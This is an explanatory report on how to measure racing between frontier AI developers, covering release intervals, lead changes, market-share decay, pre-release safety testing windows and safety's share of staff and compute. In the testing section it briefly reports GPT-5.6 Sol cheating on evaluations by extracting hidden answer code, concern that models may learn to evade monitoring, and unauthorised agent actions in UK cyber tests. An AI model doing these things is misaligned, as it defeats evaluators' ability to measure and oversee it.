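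It also matters whether the data measure a stock or a flow. A stock is what a country has accumulated, such as its fleet, and a flow is what it adds in a year. A navy with 100 ships that gains 10 every year has a growing stock but a constant flow. Mikelson, in an undergraduate thesis on militarisation and conflict, measures the two separately. For AI, a developer's installed chips are a stock and its yearly chip purchases are a flow. A developer could cut its purchases in response to a rival's pause while its stock kept growing, so someone looking only at the stock would miss the response.

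### Where the comparison with AI fails

For a government, weapons are mostly an expense, which is why Richardson's model includes fatigue. AI developers sell their products, so a company that buys more chips can sell more AI and use the revenue to buy even more chips. In Richardson's terms, its fatigue could be very low or even negative. If it were negative, the company's spending could grow without limit even if it had no rival. A study of AI companies would need to include customer demand as a separate factor. Otherwise, researchers could mistake spending increases with a common cause, such as a sales boom, for racing.

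Much of what AI can do isn't military. The same AI system might help an army plan its logistics and a shop manage its stock, so total AI spending is a poor measure of how threatening one country looks to another. Richardson's model fits AI that armed forces buy for their own use better than it fits the industry as a whole.

The model also assumes that adding more arms brings constant or diminishing returns. Smith describes an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that some new military technologies bring increasing returns. The leader's advantage then grows, and weaker competitors have a reason to switch to a different technology. AI could have increasing returns if better models help build the next ones. A competitor that fell behind might then change its approach without increasing the kind of spending a researcher was tracking.

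AI has no clear equivalent of war, and this difference is the hardest to overcome. Scholars of arms races could test their measures against hundreds of dated disputes, some of which became wars. With AI, the main concern is that companies will do less safety work, which can happen gradually and out of public view. There are also only a few frontier developers, with only a few years of history. A researcher can choose a threshold for racing in advance and apply it consistently, but doesn't yet have a comparable set of past outcomes to test it against.

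## Measuring the time between frontier releases

Release dates are the closest thing AI has to the dated disputes that scholars of arms races relied on. Every frontier developer has them, and new ones appear several times a month. The time between releases, for one developer or across all of them, is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which models count as frontier and which day counts as the release.

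### From a list of models to an interval

The first step is to choose a capability index, which scores models of different ages on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one that combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another, built from nine evaluations. An index is only useful here if it scores old and new models the same way. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, dropped the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because the latest version had re-scored only the newest models. Epoch's index has a milder problem, which is that old scores can shift by a few points as Epoch adds models and recalculates the whole index. A dated copy of the data is therefore worth saving.

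The next step is to define "frontier". A strict rule counts only models that set a new top score, while a looser one counts every model within some margin of the top. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) counts a model if its capability is in the top tenth of those available when it enters the market. A margin can also be expressed as time. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a margin of 3.5 points is about three months of progress.

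A model's release date could be the day it is announced, the day selected customers get access, or the day anyone can use it. Rivals can react as soon as they hear about a model, so the announcement date is the best choice for studying reactions. The general release date is better for studying competition for customers. The same definition has to be used for every model.

By Epoch's dates, Anthropic released six models within 3.5 points of the top score between 7 August 2025 and 24 July 2026. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Fable 5 (9 June) and Opus 5 (24 July). The intervals between them were 56, 73, 70, 54 and 45 days, with a median of 56. The table gives the median interval under three definitions, counting models released on the same day as one release.

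| Models that count | All developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model that Epoch scored | 5 days | 37 days | 24 days |
| Models within 3.5 points of the top score | 15 days | 49 days | 56 days |
| Models that set a new top score | 47 days | 56 days | None (one release) |

Anthropic appears to release models more often than OpenAI if every model is counted, but less often if only models near the frontier are. The average time between releases across all developers also depends on how many developers are at the frontier. If four developers each release a model every eight weeks, a new one appears every two weeks on average, and a fifth developer would shorten that interval without anyone speeding up. The time between each developer's own releases is therefore better evidence of racing.

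OpenAI's intervals under the 3.5-point rule were 61, 37, 28, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days, so they did not get steadily shorter over the year. Anthropic's last three intervals got shorter, but three are too few to establish a trend.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, use release cadence in a simulation of how developers, customers and regulators respond to benchmarks. They set the delay before private benchmark results appear at three months, calibrated to release cadence across 20 benchmarks and eight frontier developers. This is reasonable for a simulation, but a single figure for eight developers can't show whether any of them sped up or reacted to another.

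### How often the lead changes

We can also use the same dates to count how often a new model takes the top score. The lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the lead longest, for roughly a year, followed by o1, for a little over three months.

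The Decoder suggests that this could mean the race has become much more intense, or that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took a long time to match. Epoch's dates fit the second reading better. Sixteen models took and then lost the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. Leads of about three months disappeared over that period, but the median lead was about 48 days for both the first eight models and the last eight.

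In eight of the 17 lead changes, one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between developers only nine times. Measured by developer rather than by model, the median lead was about 11 weeks.

Some of the lead changes are too small to be reliable. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, although Epoch's 90% interval for each score is about six points wide. Counting only cases where the new leader beat the old top score by at least one point, the lead changed 13 times, six of them between developers. Globaia counts 12 changes between developers up to November 2026, using a later version of Epoch's index and no minimum margin.

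Frequent changes in the lead show that developers are close in capability, not that they are reacting to each other. Two developers that ignored each other could still swap the lead every few weeks if their launch schedules alternated.

### What newer models cost older ones

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a model loses business once better ones appear. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. They used archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages and its data service to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's capability is fixed at release and its price rarely changes, so a fall in its share of revenue is probably due to newer competitors.

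The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, which the researchers set at four weeks. After a year it had lost 96%. Because the market was growing very fast, the decline in revenue was much smaller. The median frontier version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the end of its launch period.

Newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of the share that an older version lost, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third. To estimate this, the researchers assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, had stopped gaining or losing appeal of their own, so any further loss of share reflects how much the competition has improved. They could not have made the estimate from release dates alone, because rival releases overlap too much. A version's share fell by about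 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by about 21% in the few four-week periods without one.

The result depends somewhat on that assumption. Rivals' share of the loss stays between 76% and 90% for age cutoffs from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% with a one-year cutoff. The share is about two thirds if "frontier" means the top tenth of each week's new versions. Rivals remain the largest cause in most of these variants, but "four fifths" is a rough estimate.

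OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing one line of text in their software. The data exclude developers' own consumer apps and large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch more slowly and the apps to switch at least as fast, since developers usually change an app's default model at release. How quickly a model loses share also depends on the type of work. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in about seven months, but their share of translation did not decline in the first year.

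In the researchers' model, a leading developer that stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If all the closed developers stopped together, each would still lose about 41%, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, would keep improving. So a joint pause would remove much of the pressure on each developer to keep releasing models, but not all of it.

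### How rivalry could change the interval

Releases can be regular, and can speed up, without any racing. In Zhang and colleagues' model, launching a new version has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work, so a developer waits until its unreleased capability is far enough ahead of its current product to justify that cost. The interval between releases is the required improvement divided by the speed of progress. A developer that needed a two-point improvement and progressed by 14 points a year would release about every seven weeks. If its progress doubled and the required improvement stayed the same, it would release twice as often, even if its rivals had changed nothing. Cheaper testing would also shorten the interval, because a smaller improvement would justify a launch.

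To add rivalry, the researchers simulated a game between two equal developers. The best technology improves at a steady rate, and each month both developers decide whether to release a model that uses it or keep selling the old one. The table shows the results for different release costs, given as a share of the market's annual revenue. The last column shows how often each would release if the two cooperated to maximise joint profit.

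| Cost of a release | Releases a year, per developer | Median wait after the rival's release | Releases a year if they cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 months | 3 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 3 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 1.1 |

At costs between 1% and 3%, the game has no stable outcome of this kind because each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's. The leading developers on OpenRouter release models four to six times a year, which matches the lower costs.

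Comparing the second and last columns shows how much competition shortens the interval. At a cost of 0.6%, the interval falls from four months to three, and across the table the reduction ranges from about a tenth to a third. The pace of progress and the cost of a launch therefore account for most of the interval, at least in this model, so a short interval on its own is weak evidence of racing.

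The predicted waits also do little to show whether developers are reacting to each other. Two developers that each released four times a year, at random and without reacting to each other, would have a median wait of 2.1 months, almost exactly what the game predicts. The game also makes a more distinctive prediction, that the two never release in the same month. Real developers don't avoid each other like this. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 5 February 2026. But the game has only two players and moves in monthly steps, so one coincidence doesn't refute it.

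### Does the leader respond to its rivals?

The study's most direct evidence that developers react to rivals' releases concerns Anthropic, which had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Zhang and colleagues count 30 frontier versions released over this period, eight of them Anthropic's. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's, and the researchers describe some of Anthropic's releases as responses to rivals.

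If rivals release often enough, the time between a rival's release and Anthropic's next one could be short by chance. Rivals released the other 22 frontier versions, an average of one every 5.3 weeks. If those releases were randomly timed, a date picked at random would fall a median of 3.7 weeks after the latest one (5.3 × 0.69, where 0.69 is the ratio of median to mean for random waits). If they were evenly spaced, the median would be 2.6 weeks. Anthropic's one week is shorter than both.

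The next question is how often eight unrelated releases would produce a median of one week or less by luck. The weekly dates make this hard to answer, because two releases recorded one week apart may really be anywhere from one to 13 days apart. The treatment of releases in the same week matters even more:

- If only rival releases in earlier weeks count, each Anthropic release has a 17% chance of coming one week after a rival's. Eight unrelated releases would then have a median of one week about 0.5% of the time.
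- If a rival release in the same week counts as a wait of zero, each has a 32% chance of a wait of one week or less. The median would be that short about 8% of the time, and some of the rival models counted may have come out after Anthropic's.

So the pattern is either very unlikely or only moderately unlikely to be luck. Both probabilities also assume 22 rival releases, spread over the whole period. To measure the decline in revenue share, Zhang and colleagues use 62 frontier versions from nearly the same period, about twice as many. With twice as many rival releases, the median expected from random timing falls to 1.8 weeks, and the probabilities rise to about 7% and 46%. The same would happen with 22 rival releases if rivals released twice as often as usual around Anthropic's releases.

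Epoch's data, which have exact dates, don't reproduce the finding. Anthropic's six releases in the worked example came 53, 6, 0, 42, 47 and 15 days after the latest release by a rival within 3.5 points of the top. The median gap is about four weeks, compared with about three for random dates. Six releases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that Anthropic tends to release models soon after its rivals do.

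Even a reliable one-week gap would show at most that a developer reacted to a rival by choosing when to launch a nearly finished model, because nobody can train a frontier model in a week. A researcher should also measure how long rivals take to release after Anthropic, to tell reactions from clustering. If those waits are just as short, all the developers may be launching around the same events, or the rivals may be reacting to Anthropic.

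### When release dates mislead

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points above GPT-5.4 Pro. A developer can shorten its intervals by dividing the same progress into smaller releases. If it improves by 14 points a year, it can release two models that each gain seven points or seven models that each gain two. It therefore helps to record the capability gain alongside each interval, and to decide before looking at the dates how large a gain a release needs to be counted.

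Staged releases make it unclear which release date to use. OpenAI released early versions of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. The full model led for 104 days if the versions are counted separately, but the o1 family led for 200 days if they are counted as one release from September. Epoch AI notes that in 2026 Anthropic gave partners in a security programme access to Claude Mythos Preview before its public release. Outsiders who count only public releases would date that model too late or miss it.

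Introducing an early-access stage also temporarily distorts the measured pace of releases. Suppose a developer finishes a model every eight weeks and starts giving each new one to partners four weeks before releasing it to the public. The intervals between public releases would be 8, 12, 8 and 8 weeks. The developer would seem to slow down and then speed up again, although its pace of work never changed.

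Some models never reach the public. Leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. A developer could be racing hard to build models for its own researchers while releasing models to the public less often. Employees sometimes report on unreleased models, but outsiders rarely have enough dates to calculate the time between them.

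If government officials review models before release, as in the US government's 2026 review, the launch date may also depend on when they finish. A review that always takes the same time would lengthen only one interval, like the early-access stage. A review that takes a different time for each model would make the intervals irregular, and if officials cleared several developers' models together, the launches would cluster and look like rivals reacting to each other. Where the dates are available, a researcher can avoid this by measuring from the day each developer submitted its model.

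## Measuring the time given to safety testing before release

The time developers spend on safety testing before release might show how much testing they gave up to launch sooner, which release dates don't show. But the published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

### Four durations behind one number

A figure for "testing time" can refer to any of these:

- Internal testing time: how long the developer's own staff test the model.
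- Access time: how long an outside tester can use the model before its release.
- Working time: how much of that period the tester spends on the tests.
- Final-version time: how long the tester has the version that the public will get. Testers often start on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in its development.

The durations are easy to mix up, as happened with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. One of its outside testers was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", but miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes METR's figure of "only three weeks".

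OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks could both be right, since OpenAI may have counted working days and METR calendar time. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the two accounts differ by about a week. OpenAI wrote that METR had evaluated earlier checkpoints, so METR may have had no time with the final version, although OpenAI says in the same document that its outside assessors also received the final launch candidates.

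METR later published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November and what turned out to be the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally run the tests again. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR describes the whole period as two weeks, but a reader could get at least six different figures for the testing time from the log.

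| Counting from | To the draft report (14 November) | To the release (19 November) |
|---|---|---|
| First access (4 November) | 10 days | 15 days |
| Access to the final version (7 November) | 7 days | 12 days |
| Warning about the bug (12 November) | 2 days | 7 days |

The bottom row matters most for the published results because METR collected all of them after the warning, except where it says it is discussing an early checkpoint.

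### What developers and testers have disclosed

Different testers of the same model often get different amounts of time, so each record should cover one model and one tester. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release. Sometimes a tester gets no time before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026.

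Even a single source can be inconsistent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the time outside testers had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one week in the main text but less than a week in a footnote.

The table below lists disclosed windows from GPT-4 onwards. The weekday counts ignore public holidays. Many rows rely on miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. Because miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and made corrections after spot checks, anyone using those rows should first check them against the original documents.

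| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months from the start of recruiting to release | Unknown | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" of access | Unknown | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months from first access to release | About 50 | miclchen |
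| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Access on 3 September, testing until 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access to an earlier checkpoint a week before release | 5 | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks of work | 10 to 15 | OpenAI, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside testers | One week of access | 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days from first access to release, with three weeks of work | 20 (access), 15 (work) | miclchen |
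| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days from first access to release | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days from first access to release | 11 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days of testing | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Testing from 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
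| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | No access before release | 0 | Ticong |

The usual benchmark for these figures comes from the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most serious risks and most methods of testing. Because this wording allows exceptions, a shorter window is not automatically a breach.

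Of the later models in the table, only GPT-5 reaches 20 days. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. But METR says it worked for three weeks, it shared preliminary results on 1 August, and it may have lost access before the release. GPT-5 therefore meets the benchmark only if the days are counted from first access to release, rather than by working time.

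The best way to look for a trend is to follow one tester and one developer, using the same definition of the testing window throughout. From first access to release, METR had 9 days for o1-preview, 7 for GPT-4.5, 28 for GPT-5 and 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These windows got longer and then shorter. The UK institute's windows for Anthropic's models went from about a week in late 2025 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1.

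Opus 4.6 launched on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and had the shortest window above zero. The launch may have been rushed, but to show that competition with OpenAI was the reason, a researcher would need evidence that Anthropic had originally planned a later launch or a longer test.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with the process, that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google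 and xAI.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The report is valuable because it attributes the short windows to the behaviour of rivals. Its comparison of months for GPT-4 with days for o3 is weaker, because the first figure seems to cover a whole testing programme and the second only the time individual testers had. METR had 15 days or three weeks with o3, which is longer than "days" suggests, though other testers may have had less. Short windows were not new either, since METR had only nine days with o1-preview seven months earlier.

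A less prominent part of the Financial Times report may be better evidence of sacrifice. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists fine-tune a model, or give it extra training, to find out how much the model could help someone do harm, such as developing a biological weapon. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Automation could explain why a test takes less time, but not why a developer leaves it out. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

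The report also criticised testing on checkpoints instead of final models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the time spent testing the final version matters less than it seems, but outsiders can rarely check the claim.

### What a short window prevents

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluations and standards, consulted experts, and concluded that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. Such testers can run public benchmarks and try familiar ways of getting round a model's safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software that helps the model show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. The main danger is a false negative, where a model has a dangerous capability that nobody finds.

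This is a reasoned judgement and not a measurement of how many problems testers miss per week. The public record does contain cases that fit it:

- After its brief evaluation of o1-preview, METR found that the model did no better than the best public models it had tested, but could not confidently set an upper limit on its capabilities.
- Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.
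- METR had to collect most of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results again after the warning about the bug. If the warning had come a week later, it would have had no time to do so before the release.

A longer window takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before its release. A tester who starts early may spend most of the window on a version that is never released, so a developer can lengthen access without giving testers more time with the final version.

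Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of testers, so more days mean more expert hours. But ten people working for one week put in 50 person-days, more than the 30 that two people put in over three weeks. Researchers should therefore record staffing wherever testers disclose it.

More time for testing would not solve every problem. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated on its tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 11 hours. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither estimate robust. It also thinks that traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether future models are simply learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access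 to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators based inside companies might get such access.

### When governments set the window

In 2026 the US government began to influence how long testing lasted and who could do it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks exceeded a classified threshold. Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

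The government intervened in launches before the review was ready. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models.

OpenAI was the next developer to face government limits on a release. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the next model to go to a short list of partners first and would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers and said it expected broader availability within weeks. On the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders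 and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was still offline then, but by September Anthropic had made its successor, Fable 5.1, generally available.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

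British testers then lost their early access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in early September. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October, so developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

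Anthropic may have had other reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1. A few weeks earlier, the UK institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its security. Ticong notes that the institute had tested Mythos 5 even though the government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The restrictions on Mythos 5.1 therefore don't fully explain the lost access. A testing window of zero could reflect government policy, caution after an accident or a rush to launch, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

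Government policy can also lengthen testing windows. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, used to give an outside tester one week of access before each public release. It now submits its next model to the government for 30 days, then lets trusted partners use it for four weeks before the public gets it. If the tester gets access on the day of submission, its window grows from 7 days to 58. Alder may be racing as hard as before, and may even have finished the model sooner because of a rival.

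A researcher needs to know the dates of submission, partner release and public release, and who chose each date. The 30-day American review contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that used all of it would give the government about as much time as the EU benchmark sets. Independent testers would not necessarily get any extra time, and the review concentrates on cyberattacks.

### Other reasons for a short window

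OpenAI's point about automation is plausible, because a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. If automation explains the shorter windows, developers should be running at least as many tests as before, and the tests should be just as demanding. A researcher can check this by comparing the tests listed in successive system cards. Automation probably saves less time when a model needs new kinds of test, because people still have to design them and interpret the results.

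A model that differs little from its predecessor may also need less testing. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It could handle software tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR could also build on its earlier work, so the drop from 28 days to 15 is fairly unremarkable. But METR had o1-preview for only nine days before release, even though it was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests that similarity to earlier models is not the main reason for short testing windows.

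Some testing takes place well before the final weeks before release. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o at different stages of training, and Anthropic has given the UK institute models at several stages of development. METR also proposes working with developers to examine their internal incidents and controls, and it carried out risk assessments in early 2026 and again from August to October. If such work replaces some pre-launch testing, the testing window could shrink while total scrutiny grows. Developers can easily claim to test continuously, so they would have to show that the other work exists.

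The disclosed windows may not be typical either. Developers might publish long ones to look careful, while testers might mention short ones to explain why their results are limited. Contracts can also keep the figures secret. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with testers, which treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a tester might need permission to publish the length of access it was promised. A model with no published figure should stay in the record, marked "not disclosed", because leaving it out would make the data look more complete than they are.

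Coverage of Chinese developers is even worse. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's public list, 12 describe work with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Those three reports give no information about testing before release, so they can't show whether competition with American companies has shortened it.

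## Estimating the share of staff, compute and money spent on safety

Safety work includes testing models before launch, but also studying how they go wrong and building safeguards long before there is a launch date. Safety researchers compete with other teams for staff, computing power ("compute") and money. If racing leads a developer to move resources from safety to speed, safety's share of at least one of these should fall.

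### Three shares and their denominators

Each version of the share needs a rule for what counts as safety work, a numerator and a denominator.

| Version | Numerator | Denominator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | People working on safety, with part-time work counted as a fraction | All staff, or research staff only | Leaves out work done by AI |
| Compute | Chip-hours used for safety work | All chip-hours, or those used for research | Much safety research needs few chips |
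| Money | Safety salaries, compute and outside contracts | Total spending, research spending or revenue | Outsiders rarely know the numerator |

The choice of denominator can change the trend in safety's share of staff. Suppose a developer employs 500 people, of whom 50 work on safety, 250 on making models more capable and 200 in sales and administration. A year later it employs 2,000, with 100 on safety, 500 on capabilities and 1,400 in sales and administration. The number of safety staff has doubled, but their share of all staff has fallen from 10% to 5%. Their share of research staff, counting safety and capabilities together, is 17% in both years.

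Safety's 17% share of research staff is relevant to racing because safety and capabilities teams compete for the same researchers. Alder hired salespeople to serve more customers, which took nobody away from safety. If it had expanded its capabilities staff to 1,000 instead of 500, safety's share would have dropped to 9%, and racing would be one possible reason.

### Work that is both safe and useful

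The hardest cases to classify are methods that make a model both safer and easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

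*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a rule for limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. The rule counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects as safety. The same approach suits a measure of racing. It understates safety work, but a researcher who applies it the same way every year can still see a trend.

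*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a compute disclosure that shows how much the rule matters. The imaginary developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers, small models that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The last row of the table adds an assumption, not part of the example, that a quarter of the capabilities research also makes models safer.

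| What counts as safety | Denominator | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 6% |
| The same, plus classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same, plus a quarter of capabilities research | All compute | 24% |

This developer could claim to have met a 20% target under the broadest rule, but its share under the narrowest would be only 4%. Even 4% may be too high, because Westover and Sheffield's rule also leaves some product development out of capabilities. It is best to publish both a narrow and a broad share, with a list of the activities counted in each. It is also best to count security separately, since a developer may spend more on it in order to race.

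Larsen and Dean also show the same developer after a deliberate slowdown, with capabilities research cut to 19% of compute and other research raised to 11%. The narrow share rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, and from 6% to 37% of research compute. The share of research compute rises more because it excludes the chips that serve customers.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In mid-2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the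 oldest hardware.

The pledge was vague and therefore hard to check. Quartz noted that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The percentage also applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its total compute fell. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year, 5 units a year for safety would be 5% of the total at first and about 0.6% in the fourth year.

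But this does little to excuse the 1–2%, because the team lasted less than a year. The figure is below even the 5% reading. OpenAI might have meant to spend more in later years, though the refused requests make this less likely.

OpenAI later said it was still upholding the pledge, which it treated as covering safety work across the company. Critics replied that everyone had understood the pledge to be for Superalignment. Both sides' figures could be correct, since OpenAI counts more work toward the pledge than its critics do.

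The refused requests are the most useful evidence here for measuring racing because they show that the team wanted more compute than it got. The low share therefore did not simply reflect a lack of ideas for using chips. The reports do not establish where the chips went instead. OpenAI may have used them to train a model ahead of a rival's, or to serve existing customers.

### Counting people and papers

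Outsiders can estimate safety headcount from team pages, professional profiles and the author lists of papers. News of departures is easier to find but less useful. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, after the two heads of Superalignment resigned in May. To estimate the share of staff working on safety from such a list, a researcher would also need to know how many safety staff stayed or joined and how many people worked on capabilities.

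Papers leave a better public record. Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for safety terms in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each into a single category:

- Enhancing human feedback had 31 papers (39%).
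- Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, had 19 (24%).
- Robustness, which concerns how models behave in unusual situations, had 10 (13%).
- Safety evaluations had 9 (11%).
- Seven other categories shared the remaining 11 papers. Two of the seven, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AI systems, had none.

The total depends heavily on whether research on human feedback counts as safety work. Someone who regards it as product development would count 49 papers instead of 80. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version of their count after faulty code left out relevant papers. Their count covers DeepMind alone until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and the combined group afterwards, so the company's total could have risen without any extra safety work.

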